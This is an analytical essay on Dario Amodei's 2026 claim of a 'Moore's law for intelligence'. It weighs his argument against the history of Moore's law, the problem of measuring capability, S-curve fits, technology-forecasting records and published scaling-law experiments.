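# Dario Amodei's "Moore's law for intelligence": the claim made in New Delhi in February 2026 and the evidence for it

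## What Amodei said in New Delhi and the argument behind it

"Moore's law for intelligence" is Dario Amodei's name for the exponential growth he believes artificial intelligence (AI) has shown in its abilities for about a decade. The original Moore's law described similar growth in the number of transistors on a computer chip. Amodei is chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. He presented the idea in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 at the India AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of international meetings that began in 2023. Based on this pattern, he predicted that AI would soon overtake most people at most kinds of mental work.

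Amodei's speech was short, at 314 seconds and 769 words according to dig.watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). Most of it was about India, including a new office in Bengaluru, partnerships with Infosys and several nonprofits, and a plan to test Claude in the country's regional languages. The claim about the pace of AI took up two sentences near the beginning. In the cleaner transcript that accompanies CNBC-TV18's *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026), Amodei said that AI had spent the past decade "on an exponential", which he described as part of "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence". He said that "only a small number of years" remained before models were "surpassing the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things".

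Amodei cited no data and named no measure of intelligence, no doubling time and no test on which models had been approaching human performance. A five-minute summit address leaves little room for such detail, but without it nobody can check the claim as he worded it. Readers have to look for his reasoning in an essay and a series of interviews from the preceding weeks.

### Models, compute and exponential growth

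A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text (or images or sound), runs it through billions of adjustable numbers and returns an output, usually more text. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs the function on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data, much of it from the internet. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems or programming jobs and receives a reward for success. Both stages use compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model.

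A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its doubling time, T, is how long it takes to become twice as large. After a time t, a quantity that started at Q₀ has reached

Q(t) = Q₀ × 2^(t/T).

On an ordinary graph this curve looks nearly flat for a while and then shoots upwards. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by the same number (1, 10, 100, 1,000), the same growth makes a straight line whose steepness gives the doubling time. Researchers therefore test for exponential growth by plotting data on a logarithmic scale and looking for a straight line. This test can mislead, because the early part of a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling, is almost impossible to tell from an exponential.

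Amodei thinks people are bad at judging exponential growth while it is happening. In a July 2025 podcast interview (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he gave the example of something that doubles every six months. Two years before it arrives, it is only one-sixteenth of the way there, because four doublings make a factor of 16. An observer sees something that barely works and concludes that it is decades away.

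Amodei has said that intelligence itself doubles every four to twelve months, depending on the metric, according to Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), a summary of an interview from January. The "law" therefore has no single rate, and the choice of metric makes a large difference. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every twelve months grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about a billionfold.

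### The fuller argument

Amodei told the venture capital firm a16z that near the end of his physics degree he studied Moore's law closely and read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for extrapolating computing trends to human-level machines. He used the phrase "Moore's law for intelligence" in an interview with The Wall Street Journal at Davos, a month before he spoke in New Delhi. According to the transcript in Chiang's *Read With Me*, he complained that the press swings between excitement and talk of a bubble every three to six months, while he sees a "smooth exponential line". He at first used the phrase to claim that progress was steady, at least as much as to claim that it was fast.

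Amodei set out the case at more length in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers of advanced AI. He remarked that the question of timing deserved an essay of its own and gave it only a few paragraphs. They begin with scaling laws, the fitted relations between what goes into training a model and how well it performs, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. Three years earlier, he wrote, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. By January 2026, models were starting to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. He saw similar rates of improvement in biology, finance and physics.

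He concluded from this that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at practically every task. He conceded that continuation "is not certain", but said it has "a decade-long track record supporting it". He did not repeat the concession in the Delhi speech.

The comparison of then and now shows that progress was fast but not what shape it took, because two points fit a straight line, an exponential and the lower half of an S-curve equally well. For the shape, Amodei relies in the essay on the scaling laws and on what he has seen inside Anthropic, including models the company had yet to release. He is therefore well informed, but he also has a stake in the claim, since his company depends on customers and investors who expect the models to keep improving. Lockwood, commenting on the essay's description of a "smooth, unyielding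 increase", noted that scaling is jagged close up and smooth only from a distance, and compared the description to the way people have reinterpreted Moore's law so that it still holds.

Amodei also argued that the trend probably understates how fast AI will improve. AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic, which speeds up work on the next generation of AI, and he thought that within one or two years a generation of models might build its successor without human help. This feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, so the line on a logarithmic scale would bend upwards. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, published on 13 February 2026, he estimated that coding models were so far giving an overall speed-up of only 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months before. At Davos, in a conversation that the World Economic Forum published, he said AI cannot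 easily speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and model training time.

In the interview with Patel, a podcaster who had questioned him on the same subjects three years earlier, Amodei also explained why he expects the growth to last. In a 2017 internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he had argued that clever new methods matter little compared with a few basic ingredients: raw compute, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a goal for the model that keeps working at any scale, and some technical measures that keep the calculation stable. He told Patel that he had seen little since to contradict this, and that reinforcement learning was now yielding the same regular gains as pre-training had. Patel pointed out that there is no published scaling law for reinforcement learning to compare with the earlier ones, so the public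 has to rely largely on the companies on this point.

Amodei used "the end of the exponential," the phrase in the interview's title, to mean that AI was close to the top of the range of human ability, not that its progress was about to slow. He said models had advanced from the level of a smart high-school student to that of a college student and then to the beginnings of doctoral and professional work, with programming further along than the rest. SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* (2026) explains the phrase as the endgame, the phase in which AI reaches the top of every benchmark based on human ability. An exponential curve has no end of its own, so the "end" here is set by the level of human ability.

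### The argument as numbered premises

Amodei never laid the argument out formally. Reconstructed from the speech, the essay and the interview, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI capability has grown exponentially for ten years.
2. The growth will continue.
3. Human level lies only a few doublings ahead.
4. Therefore AI will pass human level within a few years.

If the premises are true and the doubling time is short, the conclusion follows. Let C be the present level of capability and H the human level. The time to arrival is then

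time = T × log₂(H/C),

where log₂ counts how many doublings it takes to get from C to H. The logarithm gives the argument its strength. Someone who has underestimated the distance to human level by a factor of two is wrong about the date by only a single doubling time, and an error by a factor of a thousand costs ten. But the formula also needs a quantity for which "H divided by C" is a definite number, and intelligence has no agreed unit.

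In a footnote to the essay, Amodei cited a finding by METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability. Using that figure in the formula, reaching a full working week of 40 hours would take 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at his faster rate of one doubling every four months and 40 months at the slower rate of one a year. Reaching a month of work, about 160 hours, would take 5.3 doublings, or between 21 months and a little over five years. "A few years" is a fair description of most of that range. However, the example assumes that task length is the right measure of capability and that success half the time is good enough, and an employer might dispute both.

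The second premise has to hold only until AI reaches human level, so growth along a logistic curve with a ceiling well above that level would support Amodei's argument as well as a true exponential would. He accepts that there are ceilings, and told Patel that the industry's compute was growing about threefold a year and that the size of the economy must eventually cap it. The objection that no exponential lasts for ever therefore doesn't defeat his argument unless the critic can also show that the ceiling is close.

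The evidence on the first premise is the historical record of scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), indices that combine many benchmarks, the length of tasks that models can finish, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance. Figures for computing power and spending are also relevant, but they measure what goes into AI, which may grow much faster than what it can do. The second premise requires evidence about causes. Scaling experiments show how performance responds to more compute, and data on AI's contribution to AI research show whether the feedback loop is real. The track record of earlier forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust any extrapolation. Testing the third premise requires direct comparisons between AI and people. Revenue and adoption are indirect evidence, because they show whether customers find that AI does work they would otherwise pay people to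 do.

Much of the disagreement with Amodei is about the third premise. Patel asked him why he expected a human-like agent in one year and not ten, when somebody could look at the same steady progress since 2012 and expect one by 2035. Amodei's answer rested mainly on programming, where he expected AI to handle whole projects from start to finish within one or two years. But programming is unusually well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the result quickly. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said on stage with Amodei at Davos that code and mathematics are easier to automate because one can verify the output, while a prediction in chemistry or physics may have to wait for an experiment. He also thought that "one or two missing ingredients" might stand between current systems and the highest scientific creativity, which is coming up with the question or the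 theory in the first place. He gave a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. If an ingredient is missing, counting doublings along the present curve gives the wrong answer, however steady the curve has been.

Patel suggested that the missing ingredient was learning on the job. He said a human video editor gets better over six months by learning the client's tastes, but a model does not, as he had found with his own tools. Amodei replied that models can already take in about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that they learn from this material while they work. He thought that broad training together with this short-term learning "might" be enough, and that there was a good chance of solving the rest within a year or two, though he told Patel he did not know for sure.

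### Two finishing lines

"Human level" has so far meant two different things. In Delhi, Amodei's standard was "most humans for most things". The essay uses a much higher one, which he calls powerful AI and first defined in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use everything available to a person working at a computer, from video to mouse and keyboard control, and does so more skilfully than the most capable people in the world. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification as a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies,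 each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, either separately or together.

Amodei sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used almost the same phrase in Delhi, but explained it there as a set of AI agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that can coordinate at superhuman speed. This lowered the standard of comparison from a laureate to an ordinary person.

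The gap between the Delhi claim and powerful AI is large, particularly in specialised work. Most adults cannot draft a contract or read an X-ray, so a model can beat most humans at either job without coming close to a competent lawyer or radiologist. Doing so across many jobs would satisfy the wording of the Delhi claim. Powerful AI has to outdo the best specialists and also work unsupervised for weeks. A test against average people may settle whether a model meets the Delhi claim without settling whether it is powerful AI.

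In another footnote, Amodei distinguished the arrival of powerful AI in a technical sense from its effects on society, many of which could take a few years longer. By his account, an economy that still looks normal would not by itself refute the prediction. But he told Patel that "we would know it" if a country of geniuses existed, and that in February 2026 it did not yet exist.

### The odds he gave

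Amodei gave no probabilities in the Delhi speech, but he gave Patel several in the interview, all for the higher standard. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%, up from about 50% when he first saw scaling at work in 2019. He assigned half of the remaining 10% to upheavals such as turmoil inside the AI companies or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys its chip factories. The other half was for doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery on the scale of the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Later in the interview he gave the ten-year figure as 95% or 99%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three.

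Taken at face value, a 50% chance within three years and a 90% chance within ten leave about a 40% chance for the years between, from early 2029 to early 2036. That allows for a much longer wait than "a small number of years" suggests. The speech set a lower standard, which may justify its firmer tone. But Amodei also told Patel that he had "very high conviction" of reaching the higher standard within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with a 40% chance of a longer wait. These are spoken estimates, too rough to read to the nearest ten points, but they show that he is nearly certain about the direction and much less certain about the date.

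He has also estimated the chance that the second premise fails. In the July 2025 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he gave a 20–25% chance that models would stop getting better at some point in the following two years, perhaps for lack of data or compute. He said everyone would then make fun of his warnings, and he was fine with that.

### The restatement of June 2026

Amodei repeated the claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay about legislation. He wrote that AI's scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power" and that more than a decade of evidence supports them. He added that powerful AI is likely if they hold for only another year or two.

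The threshold here is again the higher one, and the forecast is explicitly conditional, as it was in January. Amodei gave one to two years in January and the same range in June, but a slip of five months proves little when the hunch is as loose as one to three years. The change in the first premise matters more. In Delhi he said that capability grew exponentially with time, and he based this on a track record. In June he says that it grows exponentially with computing power, and he presents this as a law. The new claim is considerably stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel in February, when he described the returns to training as "log-linear". In a log-linear relation, each multiplication of compute adds a fixed amount to the score, so if compute grows exponentially over time, the score rises linearly, not exponentially. Both descriptions can be true only if they refer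 to different measures of capability, and the June essay does not specify one.

In January Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". But by September, in an interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he was calling the same exponential a "warning sign that we need to slow down". If governments and companies took that advice, the second premise could fail even with the technology still far from its limits.

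## Moore's law and what a version for intelligence would have to measure

Moore's law began as a count of components on a chip. In the magazine article *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, head of research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, asked how many transistors and other components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them, but it also raises the share of chips that come out faulty, so at any time there is a number that minimizes the cost per component. In 1965 it was about 50. Moore estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this on a line through only five points, from the years 1959 to 1964.

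Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, separated the trend into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). The number of components on the most complex chips had grown about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips explained a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's surface. He thought chips would go on getting larger and lines finer, but that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. He expected this slowdown, which a straight line on a logarithmic chart could not have shown, because he knew what caused the trend and could see one of the causes running out.

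The two-year version stuck, but people have never agreed on what doubles. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years "with minimal rise in cost". *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genetics, applies it to transistors per square inch. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) mentions a broader version in which computing speed doubles every 18 months. Mollick (2006) found it curious that people called the law "the only stable ruler" for companies when Moore had revised it after a decade. According to doc.surf's *Moore's law*, in September 2022 the head of Nvidia considered the law dead and the head of Intel disagreed, though both may have been right, given how many definitions are in use.

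### Why the law was useful, and what it cost

Engineers could rely on the law for decades partly because a transistor is a physical object. Two people who count the transistors on a chip will get the same answer, and a chip with two million has exactly twice as many as a chip with one million. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on research into the law, counted 25 doublings since the early 1970s. No single technology improved for that long. *The real cost of sequencing* describes the long exponential as a stack of S-curves, each from a separate innovation that took off and then levelled out.

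Chip companies also planned their research cycles around the law, as the same paper notes, which made it partly a target. A firm that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had good reason to aim for the same. AI companies can plan this way for a doubling of compute but not for a doubling of intelligence, because nobody could check whether intelligence had doubled.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is growth of 6 or 7% a year over about 45 years, which a prosperous industry can sustain for a long time. If AI compute tripled every year, the rate Amodei mentioned to Patel, it would grow about 59,000-fold in ten years. Chips show that exponential progress can continue despite falling research productivity if the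 inputs keep growing, but AI's inputs are growing at a rate much harder to sustain.

Equitable Growth objected that Bloom and colleagues had treated every doubling as the same amount of progress. By its count, chips were already 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. It is not surprising that this takes more researchers. Even though transistors are easy to count, the answer to whether research is getting harder depends on whether one counts transistors or doublings.

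### The missing unit

Intelligence has no comparable unit to count. Farmer and Lafond call finding units that keep their meaning over time a "ubiquitous problem" in technology forecasting. Electricity is an easy case because a kilowatt-hour is the same now as it was in 1960. AI models are closer to television sets, which are hard to compare over time because a modern set does far more than an old one.

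An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of unit. Suppose that every year researchers give the best AI model the same test, made up of tasks that take a skilled person one hour. They could report the percentage of tasks it gets right. They could also report the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share it gets right. Log-odds are zero at 50% and have no upper limit. Or they could report the length of task, h, at which the model would succeed half the time. For that they need to assume how success falls as tasks get longer, for example

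log-odds on a one-hour task = ½ × log₂(h / 1 hour),

so that each extra unit of log-odds goes with tasks four times as long.

| Year | Percent correct | Log-odds | Task length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −2 | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 27 | −1 | 15 minutes |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 73 | 1 | 4 hours |
| 5 | 88 | 2 | 16 hours |
| 6 | 95 | 3 | 64 hours |

All three columns describe the same models taking the same test, and progress looks different in each. The percentage rises by 23 points in year 4 but by only 7 in year 6, so progress seems to be slowing. The log-odds rise in a straight line, and task length grows exponentially, doubling every six months.

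A very similar pattern appears in real data on task length, one of the two main candidates for a unit of AI capability. The other is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks. They estimated each model's ability on a scale like the log-odds column, and their estimates tracked the logarithm of METR's task lengths almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). A steady rise on their scale is therefore exponential growth on METR's.

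They also found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. For AI, tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Moore's law describes a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is an estimate that depends on the statistical model used to calculate it.

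### A mark for human level

Predicting when AI will overtake people also requires knowing where people are on the scale. If experts score 95% on the invented test, models catch up with them in year 6 whichever column is used, because changing the scale never changes which of two scores is higher.

The choice of scale changes the forecast. An observer at the end of year 3 who extends the trend in a straight line on the percentage scale will predict that AI reaches the experts in a little under two and a half years. The same method gives three years on the log-odds scale, which is correct, and about 134 years on the task-length scale, plotted in plain minutes. The observer therefore needs both a human mark and the scale on which progress is regular.

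Moore's chart needed no such threshold, because he was predicting only the number of components. Task length has no obvious threshold, because the scale is built from tasks that people have completed, so someone has to choose one. A working week or a month would be reasonable.

Earlier versions of the analogy dealt with this in different ways. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil compared the growing number of calculations per second that a fixed sum would buy with estimates of how many the human brain performs. This gave him a physical unit and a human benchmark, but they measured only hardware, and a computer as fast as a brain still needs the right software. Sam Altman of OpenAI borrowed the phrase for a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, which mostly argued for taxing companies and land and distributing the proceeds to citizens. In 2023 he suggested that the amount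 of intelligence in the universe might soon start doubling every 18 months, but he gave no unit.

### Exponential or S-curve

Even with a good unit and a human mark, early data cannot show whether growth is about to level off. In a logistic curve, a quantity y with a ceiling L grows at the rate

growth = k × y × (1 − y/L),

where k is a constant. When y is 1% of the ceiling, the term in brackets is 0.99, and growth is almost the same as in a pure exponential. It falls to half the exponential rate only when y is halfway to the ceiling. The table below follows three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double about once a year.

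| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

In year 5 the lower ceiling changes the result by 3% and the higher one by 0.3%. Measurements of AI are far less precise than that. When Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated METR's time horizons with a better-fitting method, some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

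*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data on an S-curve reveal a lot about the initial growth rate but very little about the ceiling. The paper describes curves that are exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so even unlimited perfect data from the first half would not show where the ceiling is. In practice, forecasters who fit S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the present. Oil analysts, for example, kept predicting an imminent peak in world production while production kept rising. One paper from July 2020 forecast a total of 14 million COVID-19 infections, but the real number was at least ten times higher.

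In February 2026, the month of Amodei's speech, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They estimated that the curve's turning point had come eight months earlier, on 6 June 2025. Their curve was much closer to the data than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But it had an extra parameter, and they fitted it to the task lengths, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithms of those lengths. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that the data alone could not rule out either curve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released contradicted their forecast.

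Ge and colleagues' suggestion that AI progress combines separate technologies is more convincing than the fitted date. In their account, each technology, such as pre-training or the later training of models to reason, has its own S-curve. The total can look exponential for as long as new technologies arrive, and it levels off when they stop. The chip industry's long run had the same structure, with innovations arriving for decades, but the AI curve so far does not show whether AI's innovations will continue that long.

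Astral Codex Ten proposes Lindy's law as a default for anyone with no theory of what drives a trend. Under this rule, a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, AI's rapid growth would have an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22% chance of ending within two (1 − 7/9). The latter figure happens to fall within the 20–25% chance that Amodei gave in July 2025 of models ceasing to improve within two years. The rule is crude, and its result depends on the chosen start date.

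### How well technology trends extrapolate

The history of other technologies is a better guide than a rule meant for cases where we know nothing else. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected data on the cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted several proposed laws to the data up to that point and compared the forecasts with what happened next. Exponential improvement was common across technologies, though computers improved faster than most.

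Errors grew with the length of the forecast. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11, so the margin of error widened from a factor of two in each direction to about five.

Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for this. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of past changes, the expected squared error is proportional to

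τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the average rate, and it becomes the larger of the two when the forecast covers a longer period than the data.

Their figures for transistors show roughly how large the errors are. Costs fell by about 40% a year on average, with fairly large shocks around that rate. In their tests, good and bad years tended to cluster, which roughly doubled the squared error. A typical forecast based on ten years of data would then be wrong by a factor of about two after three years and between five and six after ten years. That is equivalent to being about a year and a half early or late on the three-year forecast, and about three and a half years on the ten-year one.

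That is encouraging for Amodei, who extends a ten-year trend by only a few years. But Farmer and Lafond tested only costs, and only for technologies that were clearly improving. They dropped 13 of their original 66, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They also found that the faster a technology improved, the less predictable it was. DNA sequencing improved fastest and had the largest shocks. If AI doubles every four to twelve months, it would be improving at least about as fast as DNA sequencing did.

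The same research compared Moore's law with the older Wright's law. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that aeroplanes cost less as manufacturers build more of them. Under the general form of his law, cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production (the total number ever made), whereas under the general form of Moore's law it falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production. Nagy and colleagues found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law's forecast is badly wrong, the other's usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

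The two laws predict costs about equally well because production usually grows exponentially. If each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, and production doubles every two years, costs fall by 20% every two years and both laws fit. Their predictions differ only when production growth changes. If growth slows, costs fall more slowly under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases to tell which law predicts better.

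Amodei's Delhi claim has the form of Moore's law because it describes growth over time. His June claim, about growth with computing power, is closer to Wright's law because it ties progress to the resources people invest. As long as compute keeps growing exponentially, it will be hard to tell the two claims apart from the historical record. If spending on compute slowed, only the Delhi claim would still imply the same date for reaching a given level of intelligence.

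### The case for a looser law

Amodei said "a sort of" Moore's law. On a generous reading, he meant that AI has improved with the kind of regularity that chips did, not that intelligence comes in units that double. Predicting when AI will overtake people does not require such a unit. If scores rise steadily on many different tests, and each test has a human score for comparison, one can estimate when AI will pass the human score on each. One can then judge "most humans for most things" by counting the tests on which AI has already done so. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into one number.

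This reading makes the claim easier to defend but also weaker. Almost any rising series will look straight on some scale, so regularity counts as evidence only if researchers choose the scale before they see the results. A doubling time of four to twelve months would describe particular tests rather than intelligence, and different tests could give quite different dates. The looser reading also does not fit the June essay, which claims that capability itself grows exponentially and therefore needs a quantity that grows.

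## Scaling experiments: what more computing power buys

Scaling experiments come closest to directly testing the link Amodei draws between computing power and capability. Researchers train a series of models that differ only in size, training data or compute, measure each model's error, and fit a curve to the results. If the curve is smooth, they can extend it to predict how a much larger model will perform before anyone builds it.

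### Measuring the error

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token of a text by assigning a probability to every possible token. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A loss of 3 is equivalent to choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, because e³ is roughly 20, and a loss of 2 to choosing among about seven. Researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of the training data, so a model cannot score well by memorising.

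The idea is older than today's chatbots. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) traces it to work from 1993 on how models improve with more data. The best-known version came from a group at OpenAI that included Amodei. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on up to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. The loss followed a power law in each of size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not holding the model back. For compute, C, the relation was

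L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. A power law makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and theirs stayed straight while compute grew more than a millionfold. The design of the network mattered much less. Making it deeper and narrower at the same total size changed the loss by only a few per cent.

### The correction of 2022

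A company with a fixed budget must also decide how to divide its compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each.

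They attributed the difference partly to how the 2020 experiments scheduled training. Training makes large adjustments to a model at first and smaller ones later, and the 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every run, however short. A model tested partway through a long schedule performs worse than it would have on a schedule matched to the length of its run, so shorter runs looked less useful than they were.

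Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the correction was worth as much as multiplying compute by 1.75 to 4, depending on the size of the model. The usual rule of thumb is now about 20 tokens of data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers often deliberately use far more data than this, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run.

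Hoffmann and colleagues also used a different formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow, but E does not. It is a floor, set by the unpredictability of language itself.

Their values for the constants turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the points in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fitting software had stopped too early, which made the margins of error so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The new fit gave a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Unlike the original constants, it agreed with the 20-token rule.

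### What the exponents imply

Under the 2020 law, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, because 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes the same point using the 2020 chart, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 over a millionfold increase in compute. It calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

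That calculation assumes training could remove all of the loss. If there is a floor, training can reduce only the part above it, and that part shrinks much faster. With the refitted constants and the best split between size and data, that part is proportional to compute to the power of −0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute.

| Training compute (operations) | Predicted loss | Part above the floor |
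|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.31 | 0.49 |
| 10²² | 2.14 | 0.32 |
| 10²³ | 2.03 | 0.21 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.96 | 0.14 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.91 | 0.09 |

For comparison, Forethought puts GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ operations and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵. Over the whole table the loss falls by 17%, but the part above the floor falls by about 80%. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that a small reduction in it could greatly improve quality. However, the lower rows are extrapolations, and the estimated floor has a standard error of 0.03, a third of the last figure in the table.

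If compute triples every year, the rate Amodei gave Patel, the loss falls by about 5% a year under the 2020 law and takes more than 12 years to halve. The part of the loss above the floor falls by 18% a year and halves in three and a half years. Forethought estimates that growth is closer to twelvefold a year if one also counts better training methods. At that rate, the loss would halve in five to six years and the part above the floor in about 19 months. Both times are still longer than the four to twelve months Amodei has given for intelligence to double.

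Amodei's June 2026 claim that capability grows exponentially with computing power does not follow from any of this. Taken literally, it means that each additional unit of compute multiplies capability by the same factor. Under a power law, multiplying capability by a fixed factor requires multiplying compute by a fixed factor too, so each successive step takes more additional compute than the last. Capability grows even more slowly under the log-linear returns he described to Patel.

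Perhaps Amodei meant that capability grows exponentially over time because compute does. That would be true of any measure that grows as a power of compute. The inverse of the loss is one such measure, but it would take over 12 years to double if compute tripled every year. Task length may be another, since steady progress on one scale can be exponential growth on a different one. But researchers measure how task length grows by testing finished models, and no scaling law for loss predicts it.

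His January wording was more careful. He wrote that models "get predictably better" at almost any mental ability researchers can test when developers give them more compute and more tasks to train on, but he didn't specify the shape of the curve. The June essay's "over a decade" of evidence is also generous for compute, since the law linking loss to compute was six years old.

In the interview with Patel, Amodei himself relied on diminishing returns. Patel suggested that if progress is fast, a company should put more than half of its compute into training. Amodei replied that if a company raised its training budget from $50 billion to $70 billion, a factor of 1.4, each extra dollar would be worth much less because of the "log-linear setup". The refitted formula supports this, since 1.4 times the compute would remove only about 6% of the loss above the floor.

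### Pre-training in 2025 and 2026

Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail at some point. They calculated that compute-efficient training would reach a contradiction at roughly 10²⁴ operations, where the predicted loss would be lower than the slowly growing supply of data could support. They warned that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Forethought estimates that GPT-4 used about 20 times that many operations. The contradiction arose because the 2020 recipe increased data too slowly, and the 2022 correction largely removed it.

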